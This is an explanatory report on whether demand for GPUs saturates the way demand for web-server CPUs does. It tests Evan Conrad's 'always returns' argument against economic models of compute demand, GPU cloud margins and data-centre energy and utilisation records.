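# Why demand for GPUs does not level off like demand for web-server CPUs: returns to compute in training and inference

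## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are chips that carry out many calculations in parallel, and companies use them to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. CPUs are the general-purpose processors that run websites and databases. Cloud companies rent out both and have long made a good profit on CPUs. Whether GPUs can support the same kind of business depends partly on how buyers decide how many to rent. According to one account of that decision, demand for GPUs has no natural ceiling like the one that limits demand for web-server CPUs.

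Evan Conrad, who runs the San Francisco GPU-time marketplace SF Compute, gave a short version of this account in April 2025 in the Latent Space podcast episode *SF Compute*. His example of an ordinary cloud customer was Gusto, which sells payroll software. Such a firm rents as many CPUs as it needs and then stops, because another CPU would bring in "literally zero money". A firm that trains AI models, or lets a model work longer on each question, gets what Conrad called "diminishing returns, but there's always returns". Each added GPU improves the model or its answers, and customers pay for the improvement.

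### The machines and the work they do

A web server is a computer that answers requests from people's browsers. When an employee opens a payslip on a payroll site, the server checks the login, fetches a few records from a database and sends back a page. This takes a small, nearly fixed amount of calculation. The payroll firm needs enough CPUs for its busiest hour, perhaps the morning of payday, plus some spares in case machines fail. Any CPU beyond that sits idle and would not make the payslip more correct or win the firm another customer.

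An AI language model is a very large set of numbers used to predict the next token in a piece of text. A token is a short word or part of one, and AI companies count and price text in tokens. Training sets the model's numbers. The model predicts the next token, a program measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it, and the cycle repeats over an enormous body of text. The amount of calculation this takes is called compute, and engineers count it in operations or chip-hours. A developer with more compute can train a larger model or train it on more text, and either tends to lower the error. Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, to this relationship. Conrad had these in mind when he told his hosts that the GPU customer "cares about the scaling law".

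Inference is running the trained model to produce output. Every token of output takes calculation, so the compute a company needs for inference grows with the number of its users and the length of the answers they get. In this respect inference is much like serving web pages, because a fixed number of GPUs is enough for a given number of requests and length of answer.

Test-time compute is extra compute spent on one question during inference to get a better answer. The model may write out a longer chain of working before it replies, or it may attempt the question many times while a program picks the best attempt. Inference differs from web serving in this respect, because delivering a payslip involves nothing equivalent.

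This report uses three terms from economics. Marginal value is what one more unit of something is worth to its buyer. For example, another CPU is worth a lot to a payroll firm that is one short on payday, because pages fail to load without it, but worth nothing to the same firm when it has spare capacity. Saturation is the point past which marginal value is zero or too small to matter. Price elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. If GPU rental prices fall by 1% and customers rent 2% more hours, the elasticity is 2 and total spending rises. If they rent only 0.5% more, total spending falls.

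### Five claims in one argument

Conrad went through the argument in a few minutes of talk, as a single chain. It contains five claims, and evidence against one of them need not touch the rest:

1. The marginal value of a CPU to a company that runs a website falls to zero once the company can serve its visitors.
2. Returns to training compute shrink as compute grows, but they stay above zero.
3. Returns to test-time compute also shrink and also stay above zero.
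4. Better or faster output becomes revenue.
5. Buyers of GPUs therefore spend a fixed budget on as many GPUs as it will buy, and are very sensitive to price.

The section on data-centre records tests whether demand for web servers levels off. The sections on training and inference experiments test the claims about returns to compute in each, and the section on company accounts tests whether those returns lead to revenue. The sections on price changes and GPU rental prices test how buyers respond to price.

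Conrad described the curve for web servers as "a complete flat", without even a tiny gain from further machines. His argument could also hold under a weaker claim, because a payroll firm would stop buying CPUs even if another one earned it a few cents a year.

The same reasoning also limits the claim about GPUs, because a return can stay positive forever and still fall below the price of the chip that produces it. Suppose that each doubling of a developer's GPUs adds $40 million a year to its revenue. Going from 1,000 GPUs to 2,000 then earns $40,000 a year per added chip, and going from 4,000 to 8,000 earns $10,000. At a rent of $2 an hour, or about $17,500 a year, the later expansion loses money even though every added chip improves the product. "Always returns" is therefore a weaker claim than that returns exceed the price of compute, and both differ from the claim that total spending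 on compute keeps rising. People who argue about GPU demand often treat these three claims as interchangeable.

Conrad offered the least support for the step from better output to revenue. He said an extra GPU can pay for itself in inference if the company uses it to run the model longer for a better result, or to serve more customers faster and charge them. The second way works only if customers are waiting. Later in the same conversation, Conrad said that nearly all inference demand was concentrated in a few companies. Drug developers, for instance, had rented thousands of H100s (the Nvidia GPU that was then the industry standard) to train biological models and then needed few for inference. He also guessed that about ten H100 servers could have handled all the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, excluding requests to models from Anthropic, Google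 and OpenAI. By his own evidence, then, "Every incremental GPU translates to revenue" described only a handful of firms, though he expected test-time compute to increase inference demand considerably.

A company can also earn more revenue from the chips it already has. In the 2026 essay *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, the podcaster Dwarkesh argued that smarter models earn more from the same compute. He noted that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year while the compute of AI labs grew about threefold. At those rates, revenue per unit of compute would more than triple in a year. Dwarkesh attributed part of the growth to higher profit margins and to a shift of compute from training to inference. The ratio is also an average over all the chips, so it does not measure how much revenue the last GPU added.

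Conrad contrasted a payroll firm, which knows how many CPUs it needs and asks how to pay less for them, with an AI developer, which has a fixed budget and asks how to get more GPUs for it. If the budget is literally fixed, the elasticity of demand is exactly one, though Conrad did not draw this conclusion. A developer with $1 million rents 500,000 GPU-hours at $2 an hour and a million at $1 an hour, spending $1 million either way. A fixed budget can therefore explain why the number of GPUs in use does not level off as they get cheaper, but total spending rises only if the budgets themselves grow.

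### Why GPU clouds earn thinner margins than CPU clouds

Conrad made this argument to explain why he thought start-ups could not copy the CPU cloud business with GPUs, as many had tried to do. A CPU cloud buys commodity hardware, adds services that consist mostly of software, and rents the result by the hour, at margins he put at 50% or more. He thought software could not keep GPU customers from leaving, because they spend so much. If a customer rents a billion dollars of hardware and the cloud charges an extra 10% for its software, the customer can save $100 million by leaving. It could spend $50 million of that on engineers to rebuild the software's functions and still save $50 million.

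He illustrated the result with round numbers. A start-up pays $1.50 an hour for a GPU and charges $5, hoping to earn enough early on to cover the later years, when the ageing chip will rent for less. Its customers bargain the price down before it has earned enough. The rent of an H100 had dropped from $8 an hour to $2 by then, according to Eugene's *$2 H100s*. The seller's remaining advantage is cheap borrowing. A cloud that signs long contracts with customers who are unlikely to default can use those contracts to borrow at a low interest rate. Conrad credited the success of CoreWeave, a large specialist GPU cloud, to this method, and compared the company to a real-estate business.

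He advised everyone else to keep GPU ownership and software sales in separate companies. He has an interest in that advice because SF Compute rents out GPU clusters and lets customers resell unused hours, and software companies that own no chips are among the customers it wants.

The $100 million also has less to do with scaling laws than Conrad implied, and more to do with the size of the bill. Gusto would welcome a 10% saving on its CPUs too, but presumably doesn't pursue it because the sum is small compared with its revenue. Conrad made this stronger argument in a later interview, Village Global's *Evan Conrad on the AI Compute Bubble, GPU Offtake*. A software company writes its product once and sells it many times, so its CPU bill barely changes as sales grow, whereas a company that sells AI-generated video uses compute for every video it sells. Contrary Research makes the same comparison.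 It puts the gross margins of subscription software (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of supplying the product) as high as 70 to 90%, and treats compute as the cost of goods sold at Anthropic and OpenAI.

This later version does not depend on any claim about saturation. A bakery watches the price of flour closely even though it can use only a limited amount. Similarly, GPU buyers' sensitivity to price is weak evidence that their returns never run out.

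Conrad has also softened his view of what those buyers want. In 2025 he said that they did not care about a cloud's software at all. In the Village Global interview he ranked their priorities as reliability, security, price and shorter contracts. In WEKA's panel discussion *What It Actually Costs to Run Intelligence at Scale*, which appeared online in July 2026, he said that buyers choose on price when reliability and security are equal. Carmen Li of Silicon Data, which publishes GPU price indices, replied that they seldom are. Her company had measured performance differences of up to 38% among chips of the same family, especially the H100 and its predecessor, the A100. A developer who wants the most compute for a fixed budget should therefore be willing to pay more per hour for the faster cluster, if it can identify it. Conrad agreed that clusters vary a good deal but maintained that price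 decides between equal ones. Some GPU clouds may then be able to charge more than others for machines that work well, though not for the software on top of them.

CoreWeave's results fit the general picture of thin margins. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company had operating income of $207 million on revenue of $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about 6%. Its interest costs were $846 million, and it lost $709 million. By CoreWeave's own adjusted measure, which leaves out share-based pay, its operating margin was 19% in 2024 and 13% in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had operating income of $17.8 billion on sales of $46.0 billion, or about 39% (Amazon, 2026).

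This wide gap is a poor measure of the difference between GPUs and CPUs. CoreWeave's revenue had grown 168% in a year, and a company growing that fast pays for many clusters before they earn much. AWS is also no longer a pure CPU cloud. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, attributed part of a rise in AWS's margin in early 2026 to sales of other companies' AI models, including Anthropic's. Conrad had predicted that Amazon, Microsoft and Google would lose a lot of money renting out Nvidia GPUs. AWS's total can't be used to test this prediction because it doesn't separate GPU rental from everything else.

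Competition among sellers could also explain the thin margins. David Cahn, an investor at Sequoia Capital, argued in 2024, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that the CPU cloud had become an oligopoly while new companies kept entering the GPU business. With high fixed costs, low running costs and many competitors, prices fall towards the cost of supplying one more hour, as they do among airlines. Conrad's account also depends on some competition, because a customer can threaten to leave only if another cloud has GPUs to rent. But unlike Conrad's account, Cahn's implies that GPU clouds could earn much more once a few large companies dominate the business, however sensitive to price their customers remain.

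## What economic theory predicts

A profit-maximizing buyer keeps adding compute as long as the next unit brings in more than it costs. The amount the buyer ends up with, and how total spending changes when the price falls, depend on how fast the value of each additional unit declines. For web servers, it declines very fast. For a company that trains or runs AI models, several rates of decline are plausible, and only some of them imply that total spending rises when compute gets cheaper.

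### The web server

Suppose each request a website answers is worth v dollars to the website's owner, R requests arrive every second, and the CPUs can answer K requests per second. The value per second is then v × min(R, K). One more unit of capacity adds v while K is below R, and nothing once K reaches R. On a graph of value against capacity, the line rises steadily up to R and is flat after that, which is the shape Conrad described.

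If v is above the price of capacity, the owner buys enough for exactly R requests. When the price halves, the owner buys the same amount and the bill halves, so the price elasticity of demand is zero. Only more visitors or pages that need more computation would raise demand. The owner's task is to get a fixed quantity as cheaply as possible, as Conrad said of Gusto.

Real traffic varies, which rounds off the bend a little. A spare CPU that is busy for one hour in a hundred is worth having if that hour's work brings in more than a hundred times the CPU's hourly price. If CPUs were cheaper, the owner would keep a few more spares, up to the number needed for the busiest hour.

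Extra capacity also shortens waiting. In the simplest model of a queue, a single server handles requests that arrive at random and take varying amounts of work. The average time from a request's arrival to its answer is 1/(capacity − arrivals), with both measured in requests per second. At 80 arrivals a second, a capacity of 100 gives an average of 50 milliseconds, a capacity of 160 gives 12.5, and a capacity of 320 gives about 4. Doubling capacity from 160 to 320 therefore saves roughly 8 milliseconds, too little for a person to notice.

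Yet under this formula, more capacity always shortens the wait, however much the owner already has, so even a web server has diminishing returns that are "always returns". The owner still stops buying at some point. If the owner puts a constant money value on each second that visitors wait, the best amount of spare capacity is inversely proportional to the square root of its price. If the price halved, an owner who had chosen a capacity of 100 would choose about 108, and the bill would fall by 46%.

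The formula also overstates the benefit of extra CPUs, because it treats added capacity as a faster server. A second identical machine shortens the queue but doesn't process any single request faster. At a capacity of 100 requests per second, processing takes 10 of the 50 milliseconds, and adding machines would not reduce that time.

### What happens when the price halves

A company that trains AI models buys C units of compute at price p per unit and earns revenue V from them. Its profit is V − pC, which is greatest when one more unit adds exactly p to revenue. In three simple formulas for V, each additional unit adds less revenue than the one before, but always adds some.

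If the value of compute is logarithmic, V = k·ln C, every doubling of compute adds the same amount of revenue. One more unit adds k/C, so the company buys compute until k/C equals the price p, which gives C = k/p. Its spending, pC, therefore equals k at any price, and the elasticity of demand is exactly one. The developer in the earlier example earned $40 million a year from each doubling, so its k is about $57.7 million ($40 million / ln 2). It would rent about 3,300 GPUs at $2 an hour or 6,600 at $1 an hour, and pay about $57.7 million a year either way.

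If revenue V follows a power law in compute C, V = A·C^b with b between 0 and 1, every doubling of compute multiplies revenue by the same factor. One more unit of compute adds b·A·C^(b−1) to revenue. The company buys compute until this equals the price p, which gives C = (bA/p)^(1/(1−b)). The price elasticity of demand is then 1/(1−b) in absolute value, which is above one for any b in that range, so spending rises when the price falls. If b is 1/2, the elasticity is 2, and halving the price leads the company to buy four times as much compute and spend twice as much. If b is 0.05, halving the price raises spending by less than 4%.

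Suppose the revenue from an amount of compute C is V = V_max − a·C^(−α), with α above zero, so revenue approaches a maximum but never reaches it. One more unit of compute adds α·a·C^(−α−1) in revenue. A buyer keeps buying until this equals the price p, which gives C = (αa/p)^(1/(1+α)). The price elasticity of demand is then 1/(1+α) in magnitude, which is always below one. If α is 1/2, the elasticity is two-thirds, so halving the price raises the compute bought by 59% and lowers spending by 21%.

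The table compares these buyers with the fixed-budget developer described earlier. Each starts by buying 500,000 hours at $2 an hour, for a total of $1 million, and then the price drops to $1.

| Buyer | Elasticity | Hours at $1 | Bill at $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website with a fixed number of requests | 0 | 500,000 | $500,000 |
| Website that also values shorter waits | about 0.1 | 541,000 | $541,000 |
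| Value with a ceiling, α = 1/2 | 2/3 | 794,000 | $794,000 |
| Logarithmic value | 1 | 1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Fixed budget | 1 | 1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Power-law value, b = 1/2 | 2 | 2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

Returns never reach zero on any of the three revenue curves, so Conrad's "always returns" is true both of a company that spends a fifth less when compute gets cheaper and of one that spends twice as much. The claim doesn't determine how much either company buys in the first place, which depends on the size of k, A or a.

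### From model error to money

Scaling laws do not determine which of these curves applies, because they describe how error changes with compute, not how revenue does. A common form is error = E + a·C^(−α), where C is compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and a·C^(−α) is the removable error. Fitted values of α are well below one, and 0.05 is an illustrative value.

If revenue rises in proportion to the fall in error, it has a ceiling, and the developer spends about 3% less on compute when its price halves. If every halving of removable error adds the same number of dollars, revenue is logarithmic in compute and spending stays the same. If every halving multiplies revenue by the same factor, the power law applies and spending rises. But with α at 0.05, one halving of removable error takes about a million times as much compute, so revenue would have to grow about a thousandfold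 over that stretch for b to reach 1/2. The same error curve is compatible with all three outcomes, so the dispute is about how much customers will pay for a better model.

Zhang and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* that although error falls more and more slowly, the economic value of these gains accelerates, because a model that becomes good enough to reason or write code suddenly has new uses. In their economic model, doubling both compute and data gives about 2.5 times as much capability. They calibrated this figure to research on abilities that appear abruptly as models grow, not to sales data, so it assumes the disputed claim that value accelerates. The figure also depends on data growing along with compute. If compute alone had accelerating returns, each GPU would be worth more than the last, and buyers would stop only when they ran out of money,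 chips or customers.

### Models of token demand

Users of a trained model face a similar choice, because they can pay for more tokens to get a better answer. *The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) analyses this choice to work out how a monopoly seller should price such a model. The buyer has many tasks of different value and can use three kinds of tokens. Input tokens are the question and its background material, output tokens are the answer and any working before it, and fine-tuning tokens are the buyer's own data, used for extra training that helps with every task.

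They assume that each kind of token has diminishing returns. In their leading example, the value of a task is a Cobb-Douglas function, a product of powers of the numbers of input, output and fine-tuning tokens. If the exponents on input and output tokens add up to b, demand for those tokens has the power law's elasticity of 1/(1−b). Their numerical example sets each exponent at 1/4, so b is 1/2. Halving the price of input and output tokens then quadruples their use and doubles the buyer's spending on them. A task worth twice as much gets four times as many tokens. If the buyer also fine-tunes and the price of fine-tuning halves too, all three exponents count, so the elasticity is 4 and the use of input and output tokens rises sixteenfold.

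Monopoly pricing doesn't change these ratios in the example. The seller charges each buyer a multiple of cost, and the multiple stays the same when cost falls. Buyers who got no offer at the old cost because they value the service too little still get none at the lower cost, so all the growth comes from existing customers.

The large response follows from the choice of a power function, and Bergemann and colleagues did not estimate its exponents from data. They wrote that their assumptions differ from the scaling laws for training and that they focused mainly on compute at inference. Slides for a later talk on *The Economics of Large Language Models* by Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin describe a more general version of the function as "in line with observed 'scaling laws'", which broadly supports a power law but doesn't determine the exponent. The exponent matters a great deal. According to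 the Toulouse School of Economics's *How should AI be priced?* (2026), the price of models as good as GPT-4 fell by about 90% in 16 months. With an elasticity of 2, that fall would multiply token use by 100 and spending by 10, but with an elasticity of two-thirds, token use would rise less than fivefold and spending would fall by more than half.

A power function also has no maximum, but accuracy cannot exceed 100%. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) therefore uses a curve on which each additional block of reasoning tokens closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to the best accuracy the model can reach. Tests with two small open models on five mathematics and science benchmarks supported this curve.

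On this curve, halving the price adds at most a fixed number of tokens per question, about 690 if the first 1,000 tokens close 63% of the gap. A user buying 500 tokens per question might more than double that and spend more. A user buying 3,000 would increase to at most about 3,700 and spend at least 38% less. So demand can be elastic when use is light and inelastic when it is heavy, even though accuracy keeps rising with more tokens.

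Gundogan and colleagues also count the user's time. Longer reasoning means a longer wait, and a lower price doesn't shorten it. Even if tokens were free, the user would stop when the extra accuracy was no longer worth another second of waiting. A chip that produced tokens faster would move that point. But their calculation covers one question at a time, and cheaper tokens could also lead people to ask more questions or build products that were previously too expensive.

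In Zhang and Zhang's model, cheaper tokens let software companies sell more and also lead them to redesign products so that each sale uses more tokens. An AI agent, for instance, may call a model hundreds of times to complete one request. Total spending rises only if the two effects together exceed the fall in price. If a 1% price cut raises sales by 0.4%, tokens per sale have to rise by more than 0.6%. They prove that spending rises if companies respond strongly enough, but not that companies do respond that strongly.

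The same threshold determines whether more efficient software reduces the need for GPUs. Suppose a new method halves the GPU time per token and the price per token also halves. With an elasticity of 2, users buy four times as many tokens, so total GPU time doubles. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when greater efficiency increases the total use of a resource. With an elasticity of two-thirds, total GPU time falls by 21%.

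All of these economic models let the user or the software company choose the number of tokens. In practice, the seller often decides how long an AI model reasons and charges for that reasoning. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that this gives providers a financial incentive to add compute even when it barely improves the answer. Heavy token use is then weaker evidence that users value the additional tokens.

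### One seller and the whole market

Conrad called GPU buyers "super price sensitive", yet the written introduction to the same Latent Space episode attributed the wild swings in GPU rents to "drastically inelastic demand AND supply curves". Both descriptions can be right, because a customer who would switch clouds over a small price difference may still need about the same number of GPUs in total.

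Suppose 20 cloud providers each rent out 5,000 identical GPUs, all 100,000 are in use, and the elasticity of demand in the whole market is 0.5. If one provider holds back 500 GPUs, a tenth of its stock, to raise the price, total supply falls by 0.5% and the market price rises by 1%. The provider loses 10% of its sales for a 1% higher price, so it faces an elasticity of 10, even though the market's elasticity is still 0.5. It would lose even more sales if its rivals had idle GPUs to rent out.

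The same distinction appears in Zhang and Zhang's equations for how customers choose among AI models. When one seller raises its price, it loses customers to the others, and a small seller loses a larger fraction of its sales than a big one. When every seller adds the same amount to its price, market shares do not change. TSE's account of competition from cheap open models is also about switching. It predicts that low-value users will move to the open model and high-value users will stay, and recommends that the proprietary seller lower prices for those in between.

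Conrad's evidence is that a customer with a billion-dollar bill will leave a cloud provider over a 10% price difference. This helps explain why margins are thin, but because it concerns demand for a single provider, it is little evidence of whether total spending rises when all GPUs get cheaper.

For the whole market, *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) assumes an elasticity between 0.2 and 0.7 in a model of global energy use. Halving the price of AI computing would then cut spending on it by 19 to 43%. The paper bases this range on studies of internet services and justifies it partly on the grounds that compute and electricity make up a small share of the value of AI services. That reasoning fits poorly with Conrad's point, in the Village Global interview, that an AI company pays for compute on every sale. Demand for an input is usually more elastic when the input makes up much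 of a product's cost, as long as customers care about the product's price. However, compute could be a large part of an AI company's costs but a small part of what the service is worth to a law firm that uses it.

The energy model also assumes that demand for AI computing grows by 1.6 to 2% for every 1% of growth in income. Spending can therefore rise for years even when demand is price-inelastic, because customers are richer or have found new uses. Growth in total spending is not by itself evidence of a price elasticity above one.

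Demand is also more elastic over longer periods. When the price drops, a customer halfway through a three-year contract can't rent many more GPUs that month, but over several years it can redesign its products around cheaper compute. Inelastic demand in the short run makes prices change sharply when supply changes. If the elasticity is 0.2 and the supply of GPUs grows by 10%, the price has to fall by about 38% for customers to rent them all, compared with 5% if the elasticity is 2.

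### Why a budget would stay fixed

In Conrad's model, an AI developer has a fixed budget and earns revenue from every additional GPU. If that revenue exceeds the GPU's cost, it is unclear why the budget is fixed, since the developer could borrow money, rent more GPUs and keep the difference.

If the power-law buyer from the table can raise only $400,000, it cannot spend the $1 million it would like to spend at $2 an hour. It rents 200,000 hours, and one more hour would earn it about $3.16. When the price falls to $1, it rents 400,000 hours for the same $400,000. One more hour would now earn it about $2.24, and it would like to spend $2 million in total. The lower price does not change its spending, but a loan would increase it sharply.

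Only a limit on finance or supply can keep a buyer in that position. Lenders or the developer's own directors may doubt its forecasts. Conrad said in the Latent Space episode that a contract with OpenAI is far easier to finance than one with a start-up that has just raised $30 million and has no revenue. Two developers with equally good uses for GPUs can therefore have very different budgets. On the supply side, Conrad guessed that Nvidia limits how many chips its biggest customers can get, because a handful of dominant buyers could dictate prices to it. Judging how tightly these limits have constrained buyers in practice requires rental-market data.

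A developer for whom the value of compute grows logarithmically also spends the same amount at every price, even without such a limit. But its last GPU earns exactly what it costs, so more money would not lead the developer to rent more GPUs. Conrad's description is otherwise accurate in this case.

### Rivalry

Customers compare AI models with one another, so a developer may buy GPUs to stay ahead of its competitors. In an extreme case, two labs divide a market worth $10 billion a year in proportion to their compute. Each lab can win sales from the other by adding compute, and each maximizes its profit by spending $2.5 billion, so together they spend half the market's revenue on compute. If both halved their compute, each would keep the same sales and save $1.25 billion, but a lab that did so alone would lose more in sales than it saved. With three labs, total spending rises to two-thirds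 of the revenue.

In this example, a GPU returns more to the lab that buys it than to society, because one lab's gain in sales is the other's loss. The example leaves out the benefit customers get from better models. When the price of compute halves, each lab still spends $2.5 billion and buys twice as much. This kind of rivalry can keep spending high, but it doesn't make spending grow unless the market grows too.

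Zhang and Zhang use the term "Red Queen effect" for the pressure to keep up. In their calibration, with four developers and a technological frontier that advances 10% a year, a developer that stops improving its model loses nearly 30% of the model's economic value each year. The figure depends on their assumption about how readily customers switch to a better model.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much rivalry could speed up research. In the model, three labs compete for a commercial prize that tends to go to whoever arrives first, and their research carries a shared risk of catastrophe. In the illustrative calibration, competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. They would take 69 months under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff. Most of the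 extra incentive to hurry comes from the contest. But Gan chose the strength of the contest so that each lab would put half its compute into research, so the result shows how strong rivalry would have to be to produce that behaviour and doesn't measure actual rivalry. The model also takes the growth of compute as given, so it explains why labs would devote GPUs to research but not how many they would buy.

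In other industries, the private return to research is usually lower than the social return, because competitors learn from the research and customers keep part of the benefit. *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (2026) estimates that the social return is 6.24 times the private return for 831 companies with patents and research spending, even after allowing for the business they take from rivals. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and economic growth, includes an optional adjustment for the same problem. Developers invest less in research when they capture only part of its benefit. An AI lab would therefore have less reason to buy GPUs for research if its methods leak quickly to competitors than if it can hold a lead.

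Competition also limits what can be learned about the industry from one lab's accounts. A lab that doubles its compute while its competitors add none may win many of their customers, but if all labs double their compute, none gains an advantage over the others, and industry revenue rises only by the extra amount customers are willing to spend on better models.

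## Data-centre records: whether web servers stop needing more hardware

If a website needs only enough CPUs for its busiest hour, this should show in what hardware companies buy and how heavily they use it. The evidence comes from estimates of how much electricity data centres use and measurements of how busy their servers are. The electricity estimates plateau in the 2010s, which at first looks like demand levelling off.

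### A decade of flat electricity use

Few data-centre operators publish their electricity use, so researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate it from equipment sales. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2016) calculated the number of servers in operation from annual shipments, assuming that each server runs for 4.4 years. They multiplied this number by an average power per server, which depends on how busy the servers are and how much power they draw when idle. They then added the electricity used by disks, network equipment, cooling and other overheads.

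By this method, American data centres used nearly 90% more electricity in 2005 than in 2000. Growth slowed to 24% over the next five years and to about 4% from 2010 to 2014. In 2014 they used 70 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours), 1.8% of US electricity consumption.

The rest of the world followed a similar course. *How much energy do data centers really use?* (Masanet and Lei, 2020) summarises a study published in *Science*, *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Lei and three colleagues, 2020). Electricity use by the world's data centres rose only about 6% between 2010 and 2018, to 205 TWh, while the number of compute instances, a measure of how many applications the world's servers were running, rose more than sixfold. Internet traffic rose more than tenfold and storage capacity 25-fold. Electricity per compute instance must have fallen by more than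 80%.

So demand for computing had not levelled off. Masanet and Lei attribute the flat total to more efficient servers and disks, virtualization (software that lets several applications share one server), and a move into large cloud data centres with better cooling. In their 2016 report, Shehabi and colleagues estimated that American data centres would have needed over 600 TWh more across the decade if the industry had made no further energy savings after 2010, with servers no busier and cooling no better than in that year. This scenario still assumed that processors kept getting faster, so the estimate leaves out some of the savings from better technology.

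Virtualization gives some support to the idea that web servers stop needing more hardware, because it saves machines only where they have spare capacity. Shehabi and colleagues assumed that until 2010 the servers in companies' own data centres ran at about 10% of capacity, compared with 45% in the largest cloud data centres. They also assumed that one in ten of the companies' servers did no work. These assumptions were based on earlier estimates, but if they are roughly right, companies owned far more CPU capacity than their applications could use.

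Server purchases were flat too, at between 2.8 and 3.4 million a year in the United States from the mid-2000s until 2016, according to the laboratory's next report, *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024). Each new server could do more than the one it replaced. If server prices stayed about the same, which they may not have, total spending barely changed while calculation became much cheaper and many more people used the internet. Some of the added work came from those new users, so on that assumption the response to price alone was probably less than proportional, which means an elasticity below one.

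### What ended the plateau

The 2024 report estimated that American data centres used about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016. This was a little below the earlier estimate, partly because the researchers had previously overestimated the power of the largest servers. Annual use then rose to 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of US electricity. An updated *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) revised the figures for recent years down slightly and estimated 192 TWh for 2024.

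Shehabi and colleagues attribute the change mainly to AI. Servers with GPUs used less than 2 TWh of electricity in 2017 and more than 40 TWh in 2023. But conventional servers' use also rose over the same period, from about 30 TWh to nearly 60, which accounts for roughly two-fifths of the growth in server electricity. The plateau therefore ended for CPUs as well, which is hard to explain if it reflected saturated demand for them.

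The number of servers also rose. Smith and colleagues counted 16.3 million servers running in American data centres in 2018, nearly all of them conventional. In 2024 there were 30.9 million, of which 4.2 million had GPUs or similar accelerators. The remaining 26.7 million were about 64% more than the 2018 total.

Not all of this growth came from new purchases. The researchers assume that owners now keep a conventional server for 5.7 years, up from 4.4, which alone would enlarge the stock by about 30%. The machines also became more powerful. The laboratory assumed 365 watts for a working two-processor server in its 2016 report and 600 watts for 2023.

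This is consistent with what Conrad said about Gusto, because he was describing one company with a given number of customers. The total across all companies can keep rising because there are more companies, more customers and applications that need more computing power. We can't tell from national electricity figures whether websites need more CPUs only because they are gaining visitors, or would benefit from more CPUs even with the same number of visitors.

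Shehabi and colleagues drew a contrast similar to Conrad's. They wrote that AI developers will probably use efficiency gains to train larger models rather than to reduce power use, because AI models keep improving with more computation. In the 2010s, owners of ordinary servers used such gains to hold their electricity use almost constant while doing several times as much work. The electricity data don't test the expectation about AI.

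### How busy the servers are

Cloud providers let customers rent only as many CPUs as their traffic requires. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer autoscalers, programs that start more copies of an application when traffic or CPU use rises and shut copies down when it falls. A customer who sets an autoscaler to follow traffic has decided that another copy is worth less than it costs to rent when traffic is low.

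Even so, customers rent much more CPU capacity than they use. *Coach* (Reidys, Zardoshti and colleagues, 2025) tracked more than a million virtual machines on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, for two weeks in May 2024. A virtual machine is a share of a physical server that a customer rents as if it were a whole computer. Most of the virtual machines that ran for more than a day used less than half of their CPU capacity on average. Their true average use was even lower, because the study recorded only the highest use in each five-minute interval.

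Customers rent too much capacity for several reasons. Their load varies, and the gap in a machine's utilisation between quiet and busy periods often reached 60 percentage points. Some applications slow down badly when capacity runs short. Others don't fit the sizes on sale, so a customer who needs six processor cores may have to rent eight. Reidys and colleagues found that Azure could host up to about 26% more virtual machines on the same hardware by grouping those that are busy at different times of day.

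SAP, which sells software for accounting, purchasing and other company administration, is closer to Conrad's example. *The SAP Cloud Infrastructure Dataset* (Uhlig, Braun and Wählisch, 2025) covers 48,000 virtual machines in one region of SAP's own cloud over 30 days in 2024. More than 80% of them used less than 70% of their CPU capacity, and most used a small fraction of it. SAP keeps some capacity free in case other machines fail.

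Yet some of SAP's servers were overloaded. On the worst of them, virtual machines that were ready to run spent up to 40% of the time waiting for a processor, while other servers had more than 90% of their capacity free on the same day. An extra CPU on an overloaded server would have been useful even though the data centre as a whole had plenty. Low average use can therefore reflect capacity held in reserve or poor placement of virtual machines, as well as more hardware than the data centre needs.

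Idle CPUs also don't show that these companies have more than they want. A payroll firm's machines may be idle most of the month because the firm needs them on payday. Since the firm has already paid for the machines, using them in the idle hours would cost little beyond the electricity, yet it has nothing to run on them. The value of more calculation for that application at that time must therefore be close to zero.

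Google uses some of its spare server capacity for batch jobs, which can wait until there is room. *Borg* (Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues, 2020) analysed data from May 2019 on eight of Google's clusters, with 96,400 machines in all. High-priority jobs, which include the services people use directly, consumed only about 30% of the CPU capacity set aside for them. Batch jobs, for which Google's teams pay a low internal price, filled part of the gap and took up about a fifth of the clusters' capacity.

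Google's scheduling software also allocated jobs more CPU time in total than the machines could supply, because Google expected most jobs to use less than they requested. This reduced the amount of hardware the company had to buy as its workload grew. Its user-facing services behave much as Conrad says web servers do, and their load varied with the time of day. When it was midnight in California and mid-afternoon in Singapore, a cluster in Singapore was much busier than the American ones. But batch jobs run on the same CPUs and use the capacity that the services don't.

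A typical job is also a poor guide to Google's total demand. Tirmazi and colleagues found that the largest 1% of jobs used over 99% of the computing resources. Thousands of small services could stop needing more CPUs without much effect on how many machines the company buys.

### When cloud customers cut their bills

In late 2022 and 2023, many companies looked for savings on their cloud bills. Amazon reported that AWS sales in the fourth quarter of 2022 were $21.4 billion, 20% higher than a year earlier. By the second quarter of 2023, annual growth had slowed to 12%, with sales of $22.1 billion. Growth was 12% again in the third quarter and 13% in the fourth.

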